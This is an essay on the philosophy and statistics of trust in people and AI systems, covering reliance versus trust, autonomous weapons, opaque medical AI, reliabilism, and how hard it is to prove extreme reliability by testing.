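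Luhmann's argument shows that uncertainty creates the need for trust, not that uncertainty is a reason to trust. This distinction removes most of the conflict between Sheridan and Muir over unpredictability, because he was describing the situation in which people need trust, and she was describing what supports it.

The source of predictability also matters. Parents who watch the babysitter through a camera all evening can be surer of what she will do, but they have replaced some of their trust with supervision. If they are sure of her because they have known her for years, they trust her more. Someone married for forty years may feel completely certain of their partner's loyalty, and it would be strange to say that they had stopped trusting. Certainty seems to make trust unnecessary only when it comes from a guarantee that the other person cannot do harm.

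An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) goes further than Luhmann and describes trust as what people need when they cannot predict behaviour or outcomes, as with strangers. But people usually know something about strangers. A tourist who asks for directions assumes that most people answer honestly, and without that assumption would be guessing rather than trusting.

Frederiksen's interview study, *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, questions Luhmann's claim that people recognise a risk before they trust. It found that trust and risk were better understood as different ways of dealing with uncertainty than as parts of a single decision. People who trusted seemed to rely on familiarity and to keep thoughts of risk contained.

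### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen describes a kind of trust in which the question of risk hardly comes up. Trusting something in this sense means not questioning that it will do its job. It combines a disposition to accept this immediately with a second disposition to resist questioning that acceptance. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope relies on it without yet trusting it, whereas an experienced climber who trusts the rope thinks about the route. Nguyen considers this kind of trust a sensible way to save attention, since nobody can check everything.

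Nguyen supports the idea with his own experience. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on, he thought no worse of the average driver than before and depended on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. If trust were only a subjective probability, his trust should not have changed. Gambetta could answer that Nguyen's estimate must have dropped, even if Nguyen would have said otherwise. That reply is hard to rule out, but it seems forced, because people often go on worrying about things they know to be unlikely.

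Nguyen's kind of trust does not require any view about motives, so people can trust the ground, their own memory or a machine in this way. He quotes earthquake survivors who felt that the ground had betrayed them. He presents this as one form of trust alongside others, such as trust in a person's good will.

This attitude includes a prediction, since people who have it take for granted that the rope will hold. But they need not have reasoned their way to that prediction. A climber may trust a rope because of its record, while a toddler eats whatever his father hands him without having any reasons. People with this attitude also don't need to foresee individual failures. Those in the complacency experiment couldn't, yet they seem to have had something close to this attitude towards the routine.

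### A surgeon who departs from the plan

Many of these disagreements are about whether the truster has to predict a particular act, the kind of outcome, or a lasting disposition such as care or skill. In their model of trust in couples, Rempel and his colleagues used the word "predictability" only for specific acts, but a belief that someone is honest is also a prediction.

Suppose a patient agrees to have her gallbladder removed by keyhole surgery. During the operation, the surgeon finds that scar tissue hides the bile duct. Carrying on would risk cutting the duct, so the surgeon removes only part of the gallbladder. The patient has never heard of such an operation and learns about it when she wakes up.

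The patient did not predict the *act*, but the surgeon has not broken her trust. A more predictable surgeon might even have served her worse. In an invented example, scar tissue hides the duct in 5% of patients. Carrying on injures the duct in 20% of those cases, while stopping early injures it in 2%. No other patients are injured. A surgeon who always follows the plan therefore injures 1% of all patients, and one who departs from it when necessary injures 0.1%.

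A patient who knows only these rates can predict the first surgeon's acts perfectly, for a Brier score of 0. Her best score for predicting whether the second surgeon will follow the plan is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. But she can predict injuries better with the second surgeon, where her best score is about 0.001, than with the first, where it is about 0.01.

Trust does not always depend on predicting a good outcome. A patient with an aggressive tumour may know that her operation has a 30% chance of success and still trust her surgeon completely. She expects a skilled and honest attempt. If the operation fails because the tumour had already spread, she has no reason to think the surgeon let her down.

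That leaves the surgeon's *disposition* to use skill and judgement for the patient's benefit. The table applies each view of trust to the patient with the tumour.

| View of trust | Must she predict the surgeon's acts? | Must she predict a good outcome? | Must she predict the surgeon's disposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | No, as long as some helpful act is likely | No, if an honest attempt counts as helpful | No, any motive will do |
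| Hardin | No | No | Yes, that the surgeon has an interest in looking after her |
| Baier | No | No | Yes, at least that she has no reason to expect ill will |
| Hawley | No | No | No, but she plans on the surgeon keeping a commitment |
| Holton, and therapeutic trust | No | No | No, reliance or hope can be enough |
| Nguyen | No | No | She takes it for granted that the surgeon will do the job |

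None of these writers' accounts requires the patient to foresee each act, so trust does not require predictable acts. The claim that it requires predictable dispositions is much more plausible. Baier says in her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, that trust usually includes an implicit belief in the other person's good will and competence, along with a feeling and an element of will. Luhmann's point also applies to the patient, who needs trust because she will be unconscious and unable to supervise.

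Hawley and Holton can still point out that a prediction does not explain the patient's reaction if the surgeon turns out to have been careless. She would complain that the surgeon owed her better, not that she had made a bad forecast, and she could do so even if colleagues had warned her beforehand. The best counterargument is to imagine a patient with no expectations about the surgeon's skill or care. If she knows nothing about the only surgeon in reach and goes ahead because she will die otherwise, she is certainly relying on that surgeon, but calling it trust seems generous. This counterargument is more convincing for ordinary trust between adults, and therapeutic trust is the clearest exception.

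A disposition is also harder to check than an act. Almost anything a surgeon does could pass for an honest use of judgement, and Baier warns that people can hide incompetence or ill will behind the discretion that others give them. The patient can recognise a few clear errors, such as an operation on the wrong side of her body, but she cannot tell whether a single change of plan was wise. She would need the surgeon's results over many operations, or another surgeon to judge from what happened whether stopping was right.

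## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

The patient with the tumour expected skill and honest care from her surgeon. If a computer program had planned the operation, she could have expected skill from it too, but several philosophers argue that it makes no sense to expect care from a machine, and that people can therefore only rely on one, not trust it. Others think a machine can be trustworthy in a sense specific to machines. The dispute is partly about what "trust" means, but it also affects who is blamed when a system fails and what a user has to know before depending on one in an unfamiliar situation.

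### The case against trusting machines

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that the European Commission's expert group on AI was wrong to want the technology itself, and not only the people and organisations around it, to be trustworthy. He compares three accounts of trust. *Rational* accounts, such as Gambetta's, treat trust as a prediction. *Affective* accounts, such as Baier's, add good will, and *normative* accounts add a commitment that the other party ought to keep. On all three, the truster is confident in the other party, thinks it competent and is vulnerable to what it does, and AI can meet those conditions. But AI has no feelings that could move it to help someone counting on it, and it cannot bear responsibility for breaking a commitment, so only the rational account fits.

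Ryan then argues that the rational account describes reliance, not trust. When a lift is out of order, its users are disappointed but not betrayed. He discusses Herman Tavani's story about a future robot chauffeur, in which Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly and he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses because its job is to protect its passengers. Tavani feels let down, but he accepts that the robot could not have done otherwise and has not betrayed him.

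Anyone who holds the rational account can dismiss this, because betrayal was never a test of trust on that account. Ryan takes a better argument from Onora O'Neill. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable something is, but they can reasonably differ over whom to trust. For example, a country may sign a peace treaty with an enemy that has broken its word before. That suggests trust between people can go beyond what past behavior supports, though it doesn't show that a user's attitude to a machine can't do the same.

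Ryan's practical worry is that if a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, calling the car untrustworthy may help the manufacturer avoid responsibility. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

### What medicine might lose

Hatherley (2020) reaches the same conclusion about medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, arguing that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but he does not trust her as a patient trusts a GP who has supported him through 15 years of chronic illness. Hatherley likens reliance on an AI system to the burglar's reliance on the homeowner's routine, or to anyone's reliance on the sunrise.

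Hatherley's main concern is that AI could weaken patients' trust in their GPs. A stethoscope has little effect on that trust because the doctor interprets what she hears. But if an AI system became more accurate than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, a doctor who knew this ought to bring her judgements into line with the system's, and the hoped-for reduction in medical errors would depend on her doing so. The patient would then depend more on the system's judgement than on hers. Since the system cannot care about him or owe him anything, his relationship with his doctor would become shallower. Hatherley thinks this matters in itself, and also because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment.

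But doctors already defer to laboratories and specialists, and patients don't seem to trust them less for it. A patient can still trust his GP to order the right test, notice when a result doesn't fit and keep his secrets, even if she isn't the best diagnostician available. Hatherley's worry is more convincing when the doctor only reads out an answer she can't question. He offers no evidence that patients trust doctors less for using AI, which a survey could test.

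Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows for trustworthy medical AI, and asks whether trust is the issue. If a trusted doctor misses ten tumours in a hundred and a machine misses five, the patient has a good reason to use the machine, whether or not we call his attitude to it trust.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

Ryan accepts that we can trust the people and organisations that make and use AI. He says eBay buyers rely on its software but trust the company to protect them from fraud. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) calls this the "duality of trust". Song (2023) similarly argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it.

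Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it has good will and every machine in it is reliable. A simpler problem is that trust in the maker can justify relying on a system without making the system any more predictable. A manufacturer's honesty is a good reason to believe its test results, but a driver can't learn from it which bend the car will misjudge. If the system learned its behaviour from data, the manufacturer may not know either.

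### Thinner kinds of trust

Other writers still speak of trusting machines, but in a weaker sense. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says that people trust an AI when they have certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. Ordinary speech gives this some support. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes studies in which Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. With machines, people tend to care mainly about the first two. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al opposes applying the concept of trust to AI but notes several problems with the usual objections, including that some people do experience trust in AI and that people also trust animals and institutions.

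In Mariarosaria Taddeo's account, trust lets one agent delegate a task without supervising it closely. One reply to Hatherley similarly defines trust in a medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control. Both definitions separate trust from mere reliance without appealing to motives, and both resemble Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. By these definitions, the people in the complacency experiment trusted the automated routine when they stopped checking it, even though it was still missing malfunctions. An account like this needs a further test for when it is reasonable to stop checking.

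Philip Nickel's version is closer to Baier's point about discretion. On his view, clinicians trust an AI when they give it the authority to settle certain medical questions. But a program cannot be accountable for how it uses that authority. Nickel suggests that the people who build and maintain the program actually exercise the authority, which leads back to trust in people.

Georg Starke and colleagues go further and defend treating medical AI as intentional, because it carries the intentions of its makers. A program that a hospital commissioned to cut costs may well give different advice from one designed to catch every tumour, and a patient has reason to care which one is being used. But the intentions still belong to the designers. Training can also produce behaviour that no designer intended, in which case the designers' aims are a poor guide to what the system will do.

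### Trustworthiness without good will

Kelp and Simion first applied their own account of trustworthiness to AI in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023). On their view, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function. Some functions come from a history of success. Hearts ought to pump blood because hearts that did so kept earlier animals alive. Other functions come from design, as when a manufacturer builds a navigation system to find accurate routes.

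They prefer this to commitment-based accounts such as Hawley's. If a machine's design fixes its commitments, a cancer detector whose designers forgot about common tumours would miss those tumours and still keep every commitment. A self-driving car that took on no commitments would never break one, so it would count as trustworthy even if it never drove anywhere.

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi doubts that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation applies only when a machine is working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation system that nobody installs does not violate it. Their answer explains when the obligation applies, but not why a function would create one. A blunt knife is a bad knife, but it would be odd to say that it has failed to meet an obligation.

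J. Adam Carter uses the example of YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching, to raise a different problem. If it did this perfectly by promoting conspiracy theories, it would seem to be fully trustworthy on the account. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, and that this is the right result. Their reply is consistent, but it doesn't much help a viewer who wants to know whether to trust the videos it recommends about vaccines.

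On this account, trustworthiness is close to reliability, which also concerns doing a job under stated conditions. They differ when a machine reliably does something it is not supposed to do, such as draining a phone's battery. Predictability hardly affects trustworthiness on this account. Aids A and B from the earlier calculation are each right in 90% of cases, so they seem equally trustworthy, although only A's failures are foreseeable. The account could distinguish them only if an aid's function included warning the user or failing in recognisable ways.

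### What a soldier needs to know

Heather Roff and David Danks ask what would let a soldier depend on an autonomous weapon. In *Trust but Verify* (2018), they distinguish trust based only on judgements of predictability or reliability, which suits any kind of equipment, from a deeper trust based on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust lets soldiers know what the other party will do only in familiar contexts. Because thick trust includes knowing why the other party acts, soldiers can also work out what it will do in contexts new to both of them.

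Soldiers need only thin trust in their rifles, but they need thick trust in each other because battles change quickly and no training can cover every situation. A soldier who knows that a comrade puts civilians' safety above speed can guess what that comrade will do when refugees appear on the road, even if the two have never rehearsed it.

Roff and Danks consider near-future weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator, respond to changes in context and make their own plans. Thin trust in these weapons is hard to get because they may behave in new ways even in familiar settings. Thick trust is hard too, because soldiers are unlikely to know why such a weapon acts as it does, and ideas like "belief" and "desire" may not apply to it at all, particularly if it learns. Paradoxically, giving a weapon more autonomy makes soldiers less able to trust it.

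In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile. He defines autonomous weapons by what is predictable *given the knowledge of the person deploying them*. He also says that engineers are good at building systems that work very reliably in particular contexts, but less good at building ones that detect when the context has changed. The soldier may therefore have to notice, without warning from the weapon, that thin trust is no longer justified.

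The contrast between the two kinds of trust is slightly overstated. Knowing a comrade's values is useful largely because it makes her predictable in new situations, so thick trust involves prediction as well. People can also sometimes predict a machine in new conditions without ascribing values to it, as when an engineer calculates how a bridge will bear a load it has never carried. Prediction from past behaviour alone fails in a new environment, but someone who understands the mechanism or the priorities behind that behaviour can often still predict what will happen.

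### Can anyone know a learned system's values?

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, took up Roff and Danks's deeper kind of trust and tried to calculate it. Each agent has a set of values relevant to a task. Agent A's trust in agent B is

(number of values they share) − (number of A's values that conflict with B's).

Suppose a patient's values are safety, speed, privacy and low cost, and a booking program's are safety, speed and publicity. Publicity conflicts with privacy, so the score is two shared values minus one conflict, or 1. The patient can calculate this before seeing the program act, which makes the method attractive in new situations.

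The model depends on programmers having written in each agent's values, but a learned system has no explicit list of values. The formula also gives every value the same weight. It leaves out competence, although an architect who loves beauty as much as the client does may still design an ugly house.

Roff and Danks suggest three practical ways to build trust in a weapon, and think armies may need all of them. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as soldiers do with military dogs. The weapon could train with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

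Wood thinks trust in opaque AI should be based on familiarity rather than transparency, as it is with dogs. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, but a good handler can sense when the dog is likely to misbehave. An AI system's handlers would watch it being trained, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it themselves. In the field they would decide when to let it act, and would take responsibility for what it did. After a failure, they would help technicians find out what went wrong. Making handlers responsible addresses Ryan's concern about blame, though it seems unfair to blame them for a failure they could not have foreseen however well they knew the system.

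Wood's proposal is an argument by analogy that has not been tested in a trial of AI handlers, and he acknowledges the analogy's limits. Owners who trust their pets are not always better than experts at predicting them. A dog makes mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas an AI system may fail because of poisoned training data or electronic interference, and a single fault can spread through a whole network of weapons. Handlers can also get too attached. One soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, taking the kind of risk that robots are meant to spare soldiers.

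Wood's main point is that handlers can't be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. Familiarity makes a system more predictable to its handler in the kinds of situation where the handler has already used it, and may teach the handler when to restrict it. That is valuable, but it is still mostly thin trust.

Thick trust in a learned system would require evidence about its priorities that carries over to new situations. A weapon that had learned to spare "people without helmets" might hold its fire near civilians in a hundred different test settings and then fire on a construction crew. Soldiers can assume that a human comrade shares their idea of what a civilian is, but they have to infer a learned system's rule from its behaviour, unless someone can find it by examining the system's workings. So people can know something about a learned system's priorities, but for now that knowledge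 rests on weaker evidence than their knowledge of each other.

### Trusting a system to keep a contract

Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), avoid the question of motives by asking what the user expects. On their account, a person who trusts a system expects it to keep a particular *contract* and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. The contract might be that a translation program preserves the meaning of a text, or that a lending program ignores an applicant's race.

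This makes it possible to trust a system whose individual outputs are surprising. Suppose a program recommends doses of a drug, and its contract is never to exceed the safe maximum for the patient. A doctor gives each of five possible doses a 20% chance of being recommended. If those odds are right, her expected Brier score for forecasting whether the program will choose one of them, such as 40 mg, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the program stays within the maximum in 999 cases out of 1,000, her best expected score for forecasting whether it will do so is about 0.001. She can't predict which dose the program will recommend, but she can predict that it will almost certainly not be an overdose. The contract does not cover everything she cares about, since a dose under the maximum can still be too small to help.

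How much trust helps a user therefore depends on the terms of the contract. Aids A and B both meet a contract to be right in 90% of cases, but a user who correctly trusts B to meet it still doesn't know which of its answers to reject. Only A could meet a contract to be right in every case except for a list of cases that the user can recognise. The contract must also state the conditions it covers, as a reliability figure must. If a dosing program has met its contract for adults for years, a paediatrician still can't assume that it will do so for a newborn.

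## Is a good record enough to justify relying on an opaque system?

A doctor who expects a dosing program to stay within safe limits needs a reason to. If the program is opaque, meaning that its users (and sometimes its makers) cannot follow how it gets from input to output, the obvious reason is its record. Some philosophers think a good enough record justifies believing what such a system reports. That is plausible when failures are common enough to count in testing and new cases resemble the test cases. It is much less plausible when a single failure would be a disaster, because no feasible test can show that such failures are rare enough.

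### Treatments nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends opaque systems in medicine by pointing out that much of medicine is already opaque. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that structural engineers can give the reasons people expect from experts because they understand the forces on a bridge almost completely, whereas knowledge of disease has many gaps.

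A convincing explanation can even do harm if the theory behind it is wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Many researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. One trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because those people were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

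Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may not be able to explain how she weighed them. Developers can at least test a program on thousands of cases. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if nothing makes up for their lower accuracy.

He does not think a good record justifies every use. Regulators should approve a system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on several sets of data and then in trials against standard care, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

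London applies this to a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues reported. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London answers that the network was right about patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. This is a fair reply, but a hospital that knew only the network's accuracy would have had no warning of that mistake. If it had relied on the network to keep asthma patients out of intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

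### Reliabilism

London's argument has a counterpart in the theory of knowledge. *Reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. For example, someone who reads the time from an accurate clock is justified in believing it, even if they don't understand the clock's mechanism. Goldman compares this to coffee. A good espresso makes another good one tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

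Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations, which go through far too many steps for anyone to check. On their *computational reliabilism*, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Goldman's version asks for nothing more, but Durán and Formanek also want scientists to have reasons for thinking that it is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

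- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which modelled individual people, agreed closely on when it would peak but differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would infect.
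- The history of the techniques, including their failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

These sources must be reliable themselves, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain of checks ends. They also warn that a technique with a good record in one field may fail in another.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the account to medical AI. On this account, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a dose it recommends is right. Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency could replace this kind of justification. A second program that displays how the first one works may itself be opaque, so someone has to establish that it is accurate. This is a good objection to explanations added to a black box, but a weaker one to a model simple enough for a doctor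 to work through by hand.

Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both doctors accept the program's result, and they cannot tell from its record which of them is right.

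Reliabilism also has trouble with aids A and B from the earlier calculation. Because the two are equally reliable, it seems to imply that an operator is equally justified in believing any answer from either one, yet the operator can see that some of A's answers are wrong. A reliabilist could reply that the relevant process is "aid A on cases of this kind" rather than "aid A", and that this process is never right in the bad cases. That solves the problem for A, but only because the operator already knows which kind of case matters.

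### Reliable over which cases?

Any single case belongs to many groups, and a system may have a different success rate in each. Deciding which rate applies is called the *reference-class problem*. (Philosophers who discuss reliabilism call their version of it the generality problem.)

Suppose a program that diagnoses skin cancer is right about 95% of 10,000 test patients. It is right about 97% of the 9,000 with lighter skin and 77% of the 1,000 with darker skin. For a patient with darker skin, 77% is a better guide than 95%. But suppose she is also over 80, has a scar near the mole, and attends a clinic that uses a different camera. If the tests included only 20 patients like her and the program was right about all of them, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. The results for the larger group may not apply to her, and there are too few patients like her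 to estimate the program's accuracy precisely.

There is no formula for choosing the right group of patients. The choice depends on which differences between patients affect the system, and users of an opaque system often don't know which ones do.

By the same figures, if the program were moved unchanged to a clinic where half of the patients have darker skin, it would be right only 87% of the time. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a program that advised on cancer treatment, differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The problem is older than machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another, and that engineers had no way to convert a figure from one environment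 into a figure for the next. A clinic can recalculate a program's accuracy if it knows that skin colour matters, but otherwise it has to test the program on its own patients.

Averages can also hide failures that are rare but serious. Imagine a triage program that assesses 100,000 patients, 50 of whom have a deadly infection. If it misses 40 of the 50, its overall accuracy drops by only 0.04 percentage points. Developers can report results separately for each dangerous condition, but only for conditions they have thought of and for which they have enough cases.

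### Rudin's case for readable models

London's "lethal prejudice" is a problem only if opaque systems are more accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they often are not. She says that when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and test results, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

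A readable model can even end up more accurate than an opaque one, because its developers can see what is wrong with it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

Complexity also makes mistakes more likely when people use the system. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. COMPAS also does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. A judge using the three rules could see the omission and allow for it. A readable model can therefore be more predictable as well as easier to check, since someone who knows what it leaves out can foresee some of its errors.

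Rudin does not think that adding an explanation to a black box is a good substitute for an interpretable model. If the explanation always matched the black box, no one would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system and can make the clinician and the AI more accurate together, a claim that experiments can test.

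London and Rudin disagree less than their slogans suggest. London has no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is as accurate. They disagree about tasks such as reading medical images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved performance. She thinks developers can make image models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, and says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. But her experience is weaker evidence about images, because she draws mostly on work in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, often with structured data.

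*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Trying one first seems like good advice whichever side is right, since comparing it with the opaque model will show whether it is less accurate. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against all medical AI whose outputs can't be explained.

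### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has completed *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *f* that would make this chance less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*,

so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, for example, the failure rate is probably below 1%. (For the 20 skin patients, the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure of 14%.)

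The rule applies to drugs too. If 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none develops liver failure, the drug might still cause it in one patient in 1,000. London's comparison with medicine therefore supports using trials to find out whether a treatment usually works, but it also shows why doctors have to keep watching for rare harms afterwards.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

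Less serious events are much easier to test for, because human drivers have more of them:

| | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to show a rate no worse than human | Miles to show a rate 20% better than human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| **Reported injuries** | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| **Reported crashes** | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

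The last column allows for some failures during the test. It assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Requiring a record with no deaths could also rule out cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

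These calculations assume that nothing changes. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the RAND conclusion is right if the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same. A major software update or a move to a snowier city breaks that assumption. Miles driven before the change are still some evidence, but nobody can say exactly how much they should count.

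### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much stricter standard: Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The requirement formally excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft probably has many critical systems, so the figure is less extravagant than it looks for a single aircraft.

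By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that testers should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

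Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a system is and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of lasting a billion more.

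Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those they hardly ever encounter. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run to show that it hasn't.

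Installing several different programs as backups for each other helps less than it seems. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in 100 million. But in experiments, separately written programs shared failures much more often than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program. If half of each program's failures come from inputs that cause both to fail, both will fail on about one input in 20,000.

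### Why engineers analyse failures

Since testing can't establish reliability at this level, engineers also study how a system could fail. They may keep the design simple, change only a few parts of a design that has worked well, or prove mathematically that a program can never do certain things. A proof that a controller never opens two valves at once covers combinations of inputs that no tester would think to try. Analysis can also make failures more predictable. If engineers find that a sensor gives false readings when it ices over, they can warn the crew or add a heater.

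These methods also have limits. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Safety margins are less useful for software than for bridges, because a bridge that can carry ten tonnes can carry nine, but a program that handles an input of ten may crash on nine. A good record for the method doesn't prove much either. If it has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and the engineers have no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, that the next system will also be reliable enough.

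They conclude that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but that nobody in 1993 could demonstrate extreme reliability in a system that depended on complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by statistical testing. Such a system can still be extremely reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990, but showing this took years of service by many switches.

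The argument from a good record is weakest for opaque systems. Engineers can read a conventional program and look for ways it might fail, but they often can't do this with an opaque learned system. A more promising approach is to add a simple safeguard around the system. A dosing program, for example, could have a separate check that blocks any dose above the safe maximum. Engineers can analyse that check without understanding how the program chooses a dose. The check would prevent an overdose if the maximum was right.

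### Trustworthy or trustable?

Lee and See describe a trade-off between *trustworthy* automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, and *trustable* automation, which is easy enough to understand that people can trust it to the right degree and in the right situations. The best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand, so Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, though they leave it to later research to find out when.

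An extension of the earlier formula gives a rough answer. As before, *p* is the share of cases that the simple system gets right, and *h* is the users' accuracy on the cases they take back. If the other assumptions stay the same but users recognise only a share *r* of its failures, and none of the failures of a complex system that is right in a share *q* of cases, the simple system gives better results when

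*q* − *p* < *r*(1 − *p*)*h*.

If users spot half of aid A's failures, the right-hand side is 4 percentage points. A would then beat a complex system that was right 93% of the time, but not one that was right 95%.

If people have no time to step in, as with an airbag, *r* is zero and the more accurate system is the better choice. Lee and See likewise recommend giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. The complex system is also easier to justify when failures are common enough to measure and results arrive quickly, as with AI hurricane forecasts, which forecasters can check against each storm.

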